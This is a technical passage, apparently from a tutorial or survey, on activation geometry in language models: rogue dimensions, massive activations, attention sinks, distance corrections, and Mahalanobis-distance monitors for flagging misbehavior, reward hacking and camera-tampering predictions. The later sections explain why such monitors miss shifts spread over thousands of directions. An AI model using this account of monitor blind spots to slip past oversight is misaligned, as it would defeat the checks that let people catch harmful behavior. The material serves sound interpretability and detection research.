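In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one coordinate contributes at least 99% of the average cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions and conclude that anisotropy comes from a few of them, not from the space as a whole. When they removed the five coordinates that contributed most, the average cosine similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of every transformer they tested.

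The average cosine is a poor guide to how much the comparisons depend on one coordinate. It is much higher in GPT-2's last layer than in BERT's layer 11, but dropping one coordinate leaves an r² of 0.819 in GPT-2 and only 0.046 in BERT. GPT-2's layer 11 also shows why one drop isn't enough. Three coordinates each supply about 27% of the average there, and the picture changes only when all three are gone. (The study also lists results for five dropped coordinates, but for the transformers these match the results for three to the last digit in every layer, which looks like a copying error.)

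An appendix repeats the dropping test for Euclidean distance, choosing coordinates by variance. In GPT-2's layer 9, dropping one coordinate leaves an r² of 0.990 and dropping three leaves an r² of 0.002, so three of the 768 coordinates determine nearly all the variation in distance. Dropping one coordinate leaves an r² of 0.434 in BERT's layer 11 but 0.990 in its last layer, although the cosines in that last layer depend heavily on one coordinate. A good result for one distance therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for the other. The appendix also reports that a single coordinate determines Euclidean distance in XLNet, but its figures for XLNet and RoBERTa are identical to the cosine figures in all 13 layers, so only the GPT-2 and BERT figures are usable.

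These coordinates also changed researchers' conclusions. Ethayarajh found that in GPT-2's last layer, activations of the same word in different sentences were barely more similar than those of random words, and inferred that a word's activations there depended almost entirely on context. After dropping five coordinates, Timkey and van Schijndel found that activations of the same word were consistently more similar than random pairs in every layer of all four models.

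It is reasonable for one coordinate to dominate a similarity measure if it also dominates the model's behavior. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine barely changed the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between these coordinates' effect on cosine and their effect on predictions was smaller. These rogue dimensions often still influenced predictions more than ordinary ones did, but far less than their effect on cosine would suggest. They tended to take extreme values on periods and on the first token of a passage.

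### Measurements on newer models

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) contains the most extensive recent measurements, covering 21 models from five families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages. In the layers where the languages overlapped most, the average cosine between random activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, so high averages are not limited to the 2021 models.

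As with BERT and GPT-2, models with similar average cosines can have very different activation spaces. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have an average cosine of 0.99 and 4,096 coordinates. In OPT, covering 98% of the variance takes 3,477 principal components, so the high average cosine comes from a shared mean, and the differences between activations are spread across many directions. In Qwen3, two components are enough, and one might be, since the procedure allows no fewer than two. These two directions account for at least 98% of the average squared Euclidean distance between randomly chosen activations.

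The top components contain almost no information about which language a token belongs to. Holmström and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the language, a task where guessing would be 10% accurate. In the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, probes that used only the top components did no better than guessing, while probes that used only the remaining directions were 96–99% accurate. Someone who relied on Euclidean distance alone could wrongly conclude that these layers don't encode a token's language.

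A few extreme tokens may cause such figures. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that massive activations on the first token are the main reason that activations in the middle layers concentrate in a few directions. Suppose one coordinate is 5,000 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, while 4,095 other coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate then holds 98% of the variance, but it changes the Euclidean distance for only the 2% of random pairs that combine an extreme token with an ordinary one. Every measurement is therefore worth running with and without the first token, and the median is worth checking as well as the mean.

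What counts as one activation matters too. Holmström and colleagues computed an overlap score between 0 and 1, based on how often an activation's five nearest neighbors by cosine come from other languages. Subtracting the average activation changed a model's peak score by at most 0.010 when they compared single tokens, but by up to 0.127 when they compared sentences, each represented by the average of its tokens' activations. A likely reason is that averaging puts a share of the first token's extreme values into every sentence vector. (A stable score doesn't prove that the individual neighbors stayed the same.)

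Using only the last token of each prompt can give a much lower average cosine. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports averages of about 0.2 for a Llama model and a Mistral model and about 0.8 for a Pythia model, excluding the last layer. An average cosine is hard to interpret without knowing how the tokens were sampled.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested which measurement predicts that cosine will fail. The study compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models and scored each measure by how well its ranking of sentence pairs agreed with labels for similarity, paraphrase or entailment. Parupudi treats variance as concentrated when the largest coordinate's share is above 1%. That share was 41.1% in GPT-2, 15.0% in Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2% in Mistral-7B, but 0.2% in E5-large, a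 model trained to produce sentence vectors.

In the nine concentrated models, the best alternative raised the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 over cosine's 0.324. In the other ten, the gain was 0.001. The variance share had a correlation of 0.95 with the gain from switching, or 0.91 without GPT-2, which is an extreme case. The average cosine between random pairs was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.69. In E5-large, for example, that average is 0.70, higher than the 0.57 of Qwen2.5-7B, yet switching measures doesn't help. E5-large has a large shared mean but evenly spread variance, which left the ranking of sentence pairs mostly intact.

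Parupudi also removed the top ten principal directions. In the concentrated models, cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the alternatives fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%, so the improvement doesn't come merely from having fewer dimensions. It could still come from other information in the removed directions.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

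Transformers are not necessarily anisotropic, so researchers need to check for anisotropy before correcting for it. An early explanation for anisotropy was that some tokens are rare in the training data, and training pushes their vectors in a common direction, which shifts the whole set of token vectors away from the origin.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that rare tokens can't fully explain high average cosines. They also found them in models that read characters or bytes and so have hardly any rare tokens. All the speech models they tested had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers were anisotropic in some layers, while most convolutional networks, which don't use attention, were not.

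Godey and colleagues propose that the cause is the way attention compares queries with keys. In an untrained transformer block, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs. When they added the same vector to all inputs, attention concentrated on fewer tokens as that vector grew. They then followed one BERT model through training. Its average query and average key drifted along a common line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention became more concentrated. If training favors concentrated attention, this shared drift is an easy way to produce it.

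This evidence is suggestive but correlational, and two of the vision transformers, ViT and MiT, are exceptions with low average cosines. The effect can also occur without attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tests Mamba, a language model without self-attention, and finds an average cosine of 0.9999 between its final internal states for ten unrelated sentences. For the same model's averaged token outputs, the average cosine was 0.453.

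In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, which is a direct counterexample to the claim that transformers are inherently anisotropic. They trace this to the final LayerNorm, which training adjusts toward isotropy. They also found that anisotropic models don't develop during training as earlier theories had predicted.

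The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. A final LayerNorm can make the vectors entering the unembedding isotropic without changing the activations in earlier layers, and the average of about 0.8 mentioned above for a Pythia model comes from those earlier layers. Machina and Mercer refute the claim that every transformer must have anisotropic embeddings, but they don't show that transformers generally have isotropic activations in the middle layers, where most interpretability work is done.

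Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models and found that batch size and weight decay strongly affect how evenly the unembedding matrix uses its dimensions. The final activations varied much less between training setups, and no geometric measure reliably predicted performance. The experiments with Adam in the previous section explain why large values line up with single coordinates, but not why random activations have high cosines.

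Researchers also agree less than they used to that anisotropy is a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that it may reflect a useful reduction in the number of dimensions. In Holmström and colleagues' study, the model families with the best transfer between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also among the most anisotropic. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that a space can't be isotropic and also contain clusters. If a model groups its activations by meaning, a correction that made them perfectly isotropic would destroy those groups. The aim of a correction should be a distance suited to the researcher's question, not a low anisotropy score.

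### What each correction discards

| Correction | Effect on Euclidean distance | What it discards | Unaffected by rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering (subtracting the average activation) | None | The shared mean | Yes |
| Standardizing | Every coordinate has the same average influence | The shared mean and the scale of each coordinate | No |
| Dropping the largest coordinates | Removes their influence | Everything those coordinates encode | No |
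| Centering, then dropping the top principal directions | Removes their influence | The shared mean and everything along those directions | Yes |
| Rank correlation | Replaces it | The sizes of all coordinates, keeping only their order | No |

Timkey and van Schijndel tested all of these corrections except dropping single coordinates, comparing how well the resulting similarities agreed with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. They represented each word by its average activation over 200 to 500 sentences.

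Standardizing worked best, improving agreement in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. With raw activations, agreement fell sharply toward the end of the network, but after standardizing, the last layers did about as well as the middle ones or better. The last layers therefore still contained information about word meaning, even though the raw results made it look as if that information had been discarded in order to predict the next word.

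Centering alone helped in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates have a very large variance as well as a large mean. Removing the top seven principal directions generally worked, but the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still agreed poorly with human ratings. Removing only one direction gave better results for RoBERTa, so the results can depend on how many directions are removed. Rank correlation improved the results in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardizing did.

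Agreement with human judgments shows that the activations contain information about word meaning, but the model may not use that information, and the same correction may not suit a question about syntax or deception. Standardizing gives every coordinate equal weight regardless of how much it varies, which helps if the low-variance coordinates carry meaning and hurts if they carry noise. Standardized distances also depend on the choice of axes, a problem that Mahalanobis distance avoids.

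Dropping directions is a poor default for models that don't need it. In Parupudi's ten well-spread models, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information. Rank correlation avoids the choice of whether to drop directions and needs no reference set. It compares the order of the coordinates within each vector, so a value of 180 counts only as the highest rank. However, it doesn't remove the shared mean, so if some coordinates are usually higher than others, random activations will still have similar rankings. In the concentrated models, rank correlation scored 0.053 higher than cosine, and Manhattan distance, which sums absolute differences instead of squares, scored 0.028 higher than cosine. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine.

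Cosine still ignores length when applied after any of these corrections. Ignoring length did no harm in Parupudi's sentence comparisons, since the alternatives had the same advantage after every vector was scaled to length 1. But a single coordinate can dominate raw length as much as it dominates cosine. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. That coordinate supplies about 99% of a typical activation's squared length, so differences in length there mostly reflect differences in that coordinate.

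After centering, an activation's length is its distance from the average activation, and standardizing measures that distance in each coordinate's standard deviations. Cosine distance ignores length, so it is 0 between two activations that lie in the same direction from the average, even if one is three times as far away. Euclidean distance on standardized activations preserves this difference, which is useful if the difference between a weak and a strong version of a property matters.

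## Deciding whether to remove outlier dimensions

Removing an outlier dimension (a coordinate whose values or variance are far larger than the others') from a distance is safe only if the explanation doesn't need the information in it. That depends on whether the differences between inputs along that coordinate are meaningful. Several studies found that language models break down when their outlier dimensions are disabled, but this isn't enough reason to keep those dimensions in a distance. Dropping a coordinate from a distance calculation doesn't change the model, and a model can depend heavily on a coordinate that has nearly the same value for every input.

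### Three kinds of outlier

Some coordinates are large for almost every token. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) found that up to 95% of the tokens in a Wikipedia corpus had abnormally large values in the outlier dimensions of BERT-base. If such a coordinate hardly varies, centering removes its influence on cosine distance.

Other coordinates have a large variance, which centering does not change. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) counts a coordinate as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average. In that paper, the highest variance found in one coordinate was about 3,512 in GPT-2 and 4.9 in BERT.

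A massive activation is a single value in an activation vector that is extremely large for a few particular tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Massive activations appeared in only two coordinates of that model, on the first token and on the first period or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also appeared on words such as "and" and "of".

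Massive activations are easy to mistake for ordinary high variance, because extreme values on a few tokens can account for nearly all of a coordinate's variance. Sun, Chen and colleagues searched two LLaMA2 models for coordinates that are large on many tokens and found 10 in one model and 25 in the other. None of these coordinates had massive activations.

### What breaks when outliers are set to zero

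Each layer in BERT ends with a LayerNorm. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates whose learned LayerNorm weight and shift were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates out of 768. Setting their weights and shifts to zero in all layers raised the model's loss on predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. Disabling the outlier coordinates in RoBERTa raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

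They also disabled the two BERT coordinates after training the model on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, depending on the task. When they disabled the coordinates before training on the tasks, no score fell by more than 2.9 points. The tasks therefore hardly require these coordinates, but a network that has learned to use them performs much worse without them.

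*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found similar damage in models with up to 13 billion parameters. It defined an outlier feature as a coordinate whose magnitude reaches 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. No model had more than seven. Setting them to zero reduced the largest attention weight from about 40% to about 20% on average and raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, by 600–1,000%. Zeroing seven random coordinates raised perplexity by 0.1%.

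Timkey and van Schijndel found a much smaller effect: zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. This may be because they zeroed one coordinate in one late layer at a time, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues disabled theirs throughout the network. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both coordinates in the last layer alone, it did little harm, and the damage grew as they included earlier layers.

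Zeroing a coordinate can't settle whether a distance should include it. If a coordinate averages 50 and varies by 2, setting it to zero removes both the average and the variation. In LayerNorm, the shift adds the same amount to a coordinate for every token, and the weight scales the differences between tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues removed both at once, so their experiment shows that the model depends on the coordinate, but not whether it depends on those differences.

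### Replacing outliers with their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues separated the two by running the model once with its massive activations set to zero and once with them set to their average over 100 texts. They changed the values only in the layer where the massive activations first appear. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text. The two LLaMA2 rows come from the earlier study, and the rest come from Owen and colleagues.

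| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | Infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | About 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting massive activations to zero can destroy a model or have no effect, and Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which will happen. Setting them to their average was harmless in all eight models. The models that break down under zeroing therefore depend on these activations being large, but depend little on how they vary from text to text. Owen and colleagues averaged first tokens and later tokens separately, so the replacement values still distinguished the two.

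### How a constant can be essential

The link between massive activations and attention explains why a nearly constant value matters so much. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these activations appear and disappear in Llama and Qwen models. An early feed-forward block adds huge values to a token whose vector points in a particular direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text and turns its vector toward that direction. In the seven models they tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Later layers barely change these values until one or a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding the opposite amount.

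Normalization makes tokens that share a very large outlier coordinate nearly identical. Suppose one coordinate is 2,500 and the other 4,095 have a typical size of 0.5. The vector's length is almost exactly 2,500, so dividing by it leaves the other coordinates close to zero. The attention keys computed from such vectors hardly depend on the text, and many attention heads learn to give them a high score. A token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. Softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to 1, so a head can put its weight on a sink when no earlier token is relevant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that a sink contributes nearly the same value to the attention output of every later token, so it works like a fixed bias.

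Setting the coordinate with value 2,500 to zero would reduce the vector's length to about 32. After normalization, the other coordinates would be about 78 times larger than usual, and the sink's key would change completely. Setting that coordinate to its average instead changes almost nothing.

A massive activation varies little relative to its size, but that variation can still dominate Euclidean distance. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while more typical values had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. Two texts would typically differ by about 200 in that coordinate, compared with about 45 in all the ordinary coordinates together. Most of the distance would therefore come from a difference that has almost no effect on the model's performance. Cosine distance also fails, because the activation vectors of these tokens all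 point in nearly the same direction, so the distances between them are close to zero.

The ablation studies don't contradict the case for dropping outliers, because zeroing a coordinate is different from comparing its values on two inputs. Suppose a later step multiplies coordinate i by a weight w. Setting the coordinate to zero changes the result by wxᵢ, while replacing it with its value from another input changes the result by w(xᵢ − yᵢ). When xᵢ is large but close to yᵢ, the first change can be large even though the second is negligible, and only the second reflects how the two inputs differ.

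### Outliers that carry task information

Some outlier dimensions differ between inputs in useful ways. Rudman and colleagues trained eight small models on five two-way classification tasks, such as whether a film review is positive. They then classified each input using only the coordinate with the highest variance and a single threshold, chosen with 500 training sentences. GPT-2's average score fell only from 81.9 to 79.7, while BERT's fell from 83.6 to 69.4. Averaged over tasks, the relative drops were 2.85% and 16.33%.

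The results also vary between tasks. In Pythia-410M, one coordinate did as well as the whole network at judging whether a passage answers a question (91.4), but on a test of logical entailment it scored 47.7, against 71.9 for the whole network. In BERT, the fifth-largest outlier was almost enough on its own for the question task, but the largest was not. If one outlier is uninformative on one task, it is therefore risky to infer that other outliers are too, or that it is uninformative on other tasks.

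This experiment shows that one coordinate can be enough to separate the classes, but not that the others lack the same information, so dropping it might leave the classes just as easy to separate. Rudman and colleagues also trained the models on the tasks before looking for the labels. The same three outliers dominated GPT-2 before and after training, so training may have placed the labels in coordinates that already had high variance.

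Outlier dimensions in the last layer can also affect predictions directly. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that they raise the probabilities of frequent words in many modern models, and that the other dimensions can outweigh them when a rarer word fits the context. Removing these outliers may be appropriate when studying word meaning, but not when studying why the model predicted a common word.

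### Why models develop outliers

An early explanation for outlier dimensions was token frequency. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) found that values in these dimensions correlate with how often a token occurs in the training data. To test whether frequency is a cause, the study compared three versions of a small BERT, each trained with a different way of splitting text and adding separator tokens. Disabling the worst outlier lowered accuracy on an inference task by 31.8 points in one version, 12.7 in another and 2.4 in the third. How the training text is prepared can therefore change how much a model depends on its outliers, but this doesn't explain why the largest values occur at the first token, whatever word is there.

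The need for attention sinks explains that better. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head as a built-in sink. The model performed as well as the standard GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. Another approach is to add a gate that scales down a head's output depending on the input. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which such a gate reduced the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94.

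Normalization also matters because it turns a huge value into a nearly constant vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one design choice at a time. The largest value in their standard model was 3,818. Normalizing each block's output as well as its input reduced this to 520, and replacing normalization with a bounded function applied to each coordinate reduced it to 153. Perplexity stayed about the same, and sinks were about as common or more common. Massive activations are therefore only one way to create a sink.

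*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found that replacing normalization with the same kind of bounded function made training less stable and the final model worse, and that clipping large values sometimes made training diverge. The paper argues that models use outliers to control how much normalization shrinks the other coordinates. Adding gates or an extra learned vector provided this control without large values in the residual stream. The studies disagree about the bounded function, but both found changes to the architecture that suppress outliers without hurting performance.

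The earlier experiments showed that the optimizer Adam helps explain why large values line up with single coordinates. *From Attention to Activation*, which reports one of those experiments, also rules out feed-forward biases and per-coordinate normalization weights as the cause. Llama models have outliers without those biases, and outliers persisted in a GPT-2 without those weights. Changing the optimizer may not be enough to prevent outliers, however. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the alternative optimizer Muon doesn't suppress them sufficiently by itself, but a training recipe that combines it with two other changes does. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters that was trained this way on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

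### What still holds for newer models

Massive activations remain common. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 recent open models, and 20 met the criterion of Sun, Chen and colleagues. The largest activation was about 700,000 in Gemma-3-27B and 17,664 in Qwen3-8B. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models failed the criterion, with peaks between 122 and 956. Qwen2.5-1.5B also failed, but only because its median was high, and its largest value of 7,968 could still dominate a distance.

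Massive activations can persist even when a model has a built-in attention sink. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has a sink that takes 34–48% of the attention, according to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), yet Chen and colleagues measured activations of about 43,000 in the same model. Owen and colleagues also found that the extra keys and values that worked in GPT-2 were ineffective in some other cases.

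The share of variance in the largest coordinates also differs widely between models, as does the effect of removing a coordinate, so a list of outliers from one model is not a reliable guide to another. In the models studied in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the top coordinate held between 1% and 17% of the variance, averaging about 9%. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared activations from different layers using cosine similarity. Removing one coordinate changed the results greatly in LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, but barely changed them in Llama-3.1-8B.

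### A procedure for removal

The following steps apply to one model and one layer at a time.

1. Exclude special tokens. Leave out the first token and any start-of-text marker, then search the rest for massive activations, since periods, line breaks and short common words have them in some models. Plot the lengths of the activations too, because a model like Qwen2.5-1.5B can fail the formal criterion and still have extreme values. Leaving out the first token costs little, since in a model that reads from left to right its activation can't depend on the rest of the text. If the question is about one of these tokens, such as a line break from which a probe reads its score, compare it only with tokens of the same kind.

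2. Center the remaining activations. Compute the average after the exclusions, or the extreme tokens will distort it. Then recompute the variances to see which outliers are left.

3. Test whether removal changes the explanation. Drop the coordinates with the highest variance, and separately the top principal directions, then repeat the whole analysis, whether that is a list of neighbors, a reconstruction error or a comparison of probes. Do the same with random coordinates as a control. If the conclusion stays the same, keep the outliers and report the test. A milder version, which *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* uses, caps the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations from their average instead of deleting them.

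4. If the conclusion changes, test whether ablation changes the output. Replace the outliers with their averages, not with zero, and measure the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. Replace them together as well as one at a time. In GPT-2 large, Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied perplexity by more than 300. Use inputs that show the behavior under study, because an average over ordinary text can hide an effect on rare cases such as deceptive answers.

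If the output changes in the last test, the model uses the variation in those coordinates, so rescaling them is better than removing them. If the output stays the same, removing them is reasonable when explaining what the model uses. The unchanged output doesn't justify removing them when making claims about what information the activations contain, since a probe may be able to read a property from a coordinate that the model ignores.

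## Using Mahalanobis distance to compare activations and flag unusual ones

Mahalanobis distance can measure how unusual an activation is relative to a reference set, so it could flag behavior that nobody anticipated. In recent tests on language models, it caught some failures that a safety classifier missed. But it also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language and missed models that were clearly misbehaving. One reason for these misses is that activations vary in thousands of directions and the distance weights them all equally, so a large change in one direction can go unnoticed.

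### From a reference set to a score

The score of a single activation x is its distance d from the average activation μ of the reference set:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The reference set defines what counts as normal. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses about 206,000 harmless examples, so a high score means an input is unlike those. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses responses that the model wrote before it was trained on human feedback. A response that scores high is unlike those earlier ones, perhaps because the model has learned to game the reward.

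The researcher also has to reduce each text to one activation. Averaging the activations of its tokens can hide an anomaly. For example, two tokens with activations at 5 and −5 along some direction have the same average as two tokens at 0. *AP-OOD* (2026) illustrates this failure.

The next steps are to estimate μ and Σ and to invert Σ. Oursland (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, writes the result as a sum over the principal components of the reference set:

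d² = c₁²/λ₁ + … + cₙ²/λₙ

Here cᵢ is how far x lies from the average along component i, and λᵢ is the variance along that component. Dividing each cᵢ by √λᵢ whitens the activations. Any rotation of the whitened activations is an equally valid whitening and leaves the distances unchanged, so the individual whitened coordinates have no special meaning.

If normal activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, ranking activations by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) derives this by showing that the squared distance is twice the negative log-likelihood plus a constant.

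### Why small variances make the distance unstable

Dividing by a small variance magnifies any error in estimating it. In the toy model from the first section, the second coordinate has a variance of 0.0625, and candidate B is six standard deviations from the query. An estimate of 0.01 would put B 15 standard deviations away.

When the covariance is estimated from limited data, the smallest variances come out too small and the largest too large. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the reference set has twice as many activations as coordinates. For Gaussian data in many dimensions, the estimated variances then range from about 0.09 to 2.9, and new activations from the same distribution have about twice the average squared distance of the reference activations. With ten times as many activations as coordinates, the average for new activations is still about 11% higher. The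 threshold for flagging activations should therefore be set on ordinary activations not used to estimate the covariance.

Researchers often add a small constant ε to every variance. This stops directions with little variance from dominating the distance, and it barely affects directions whose variance is much larger than ε. Shrinkage does something similar by replacing the covariance matrix Σ with (1 − α)Σ + αmI, where m is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data.

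These corrections can change which activations are neighbors. Adding 1 to both variances in the toy model lowers B's distance from 6.00 to 1.46 and C's from 4.47 to 2.19, so B becomes closer than C. A list of Mahalanobis neighbors is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports the constant added to the variances.

Truncation is more drastic because it keeps only the top k principal components. If we keep only the first component of the toy model, B's distance from the query falls from 6 to 0, because the two differ only in the second coordinate.

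### Which variation counts as normal

The total covariance reflects differences between groups of reference activations as well as differences within them. Suppose half the reference texts are about cooking and half about law. Along one direction, the cooking texts average −10 and the law texts average 10, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. The overall average is 0 and the total variance is 101. An activation at 0 therefore has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 along this direction when computed with the total covariance, even though no reference text is near it.

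The within-class covariance leaves out the differences between groups. We estimate it by subtracting each group's average from its members and computing a single covariance from all the differences. With this covariance, the activation at 0 is ten standard deviations from the average of each group. We can use the within-class covariance to check whether an activation fits any known group, and the total covariance to check whether it is unusual for the set as a whole.

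Lee and colleagues popularized the within-class version in 2018 for detecting inputs unlike a classifier's training data. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes their score as the distance to the nearest class average, with one covariance shared by all classes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies this to safety monitoring by computing one average for safe prompts and another for unsafe prompts, then flagging inputs far from both as unfamiliar.

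A third choice, the noise covariance, is often more useful for comparing pairs of activations. It describes how activations vary while the property under study stays fixed. To estimate it, a researcher can collect activations for several rewordings of each statement, subtract each statement's average activation, and compute the covariance of the pooled remainders. A large distance then means that two activations differ by more than rewording would explain.

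The choice could have mattered in Godoy Ortiz's study, where Mahalanobis distance put free rewordings of one property farther apart than sentences about different properties. A covariance estimated from rewordings would have given less weight to the directions in which wording varies. (The same choice arises for probe directions, which need Σ in place of its inverse.)

### How a clear shift disappears among 8,192 directions

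Suppose activations have 8,192 coordinates and follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance we know exactly. Each term in the sum for d² has mean 1 and variance 2, so d² has mean 8,192 and standard deviation √(2 × 8,192) = 128.

Suppose some bad behavior shifts activations by three standard deviations in one direction. The average of that direction's term rises from 1 to 1 + 3² = 10, which adds 9 to the total. This is 7% of the total's standard deviation of 128, which is too small to notice.

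If the shifted direction is among the top 100 principal components, truncating to those components helps. The squared distance then averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so the same increase of 9 is 64% of a standard deviation. The table shows the effect on detection, measured by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

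| Directions in the score | Average d² for normal activations | Standard deviation | AUROC | Bad examples caught when 1% of normal ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8,192 | 8,192 | 128 | 0.52 | 1.2% |
| Top 100 | 100 | 14 | 0.67 | 5% |
| Only the shifted one | 1 | 1.4 | 0.97 | 66% |

Even with 100 components, the detector misses 95% of the bad examples. Truncation also makes detection worse when the change is spread across many directions. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every direction adds 737 to the full squared distance, almost six times that distance's standard deviation, but only 9 to the truncated squared distance.

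The same dilution affects comparisons between pairs of activations. In this example, the squared distance between two random activations averages 16,384, with a standard deviation of 256. If the two match exactly in their top 100 components and are otherwise unrelated, the average falls by only 200. They might therefore share everything a researcher would recognize as meaning and still not be close neighbors under full Mahalanobis distance.

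Real activations are not Gaussian, so their squared Mahalanobis distances can vary more than a Gaussian model predicts. If an activation lies 5% farther from the average in every direction, its squared distance rises by about 10%. In 8,192 dimensions, that is an increase of about 840, far more than the standard deviation of 128 for Gaussian activations. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces the uneven performance of Mahalanobis detectors on image models to large variations in the length of activations. Scaling every activation to the same length improved detection consistently across 44 models. In a language model with massive activations, a few coordinates can determine that length, so they need to be dealt with before scaling.

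The main drawback of truncation is that it discards any signal in low-variance directions, which may be where the best signals are. According to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the most informative anomalies appear in coordinates that hardly vary on clean inputs. The paper's detector takes the change in the residual stream between consecutive layers and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This diagonal version of Mahalanobis distance keeps low-variance coordinates and needs no matrix inversion, but it ignores correlations and depends on the choice of axes.

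Another remedy is relative Mahalanobis distance, which *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) introduced because the ordinary version often fails on inputs that resemble the training data. It subtracts the squared distance under the total covariance from the squared distance to the nearest class average. In directions where the classes don't differ, the terms of the two distances nearly cancel. This removes much of the irrelevant variation, but also any anomaly in those directions.

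### The test on "quirky" language models

The most detailed public comparison of these scores on language models comes from research on mechanistic anomaly detection, the search for signs that a model is producing its output abnormally. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The goal is to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras.

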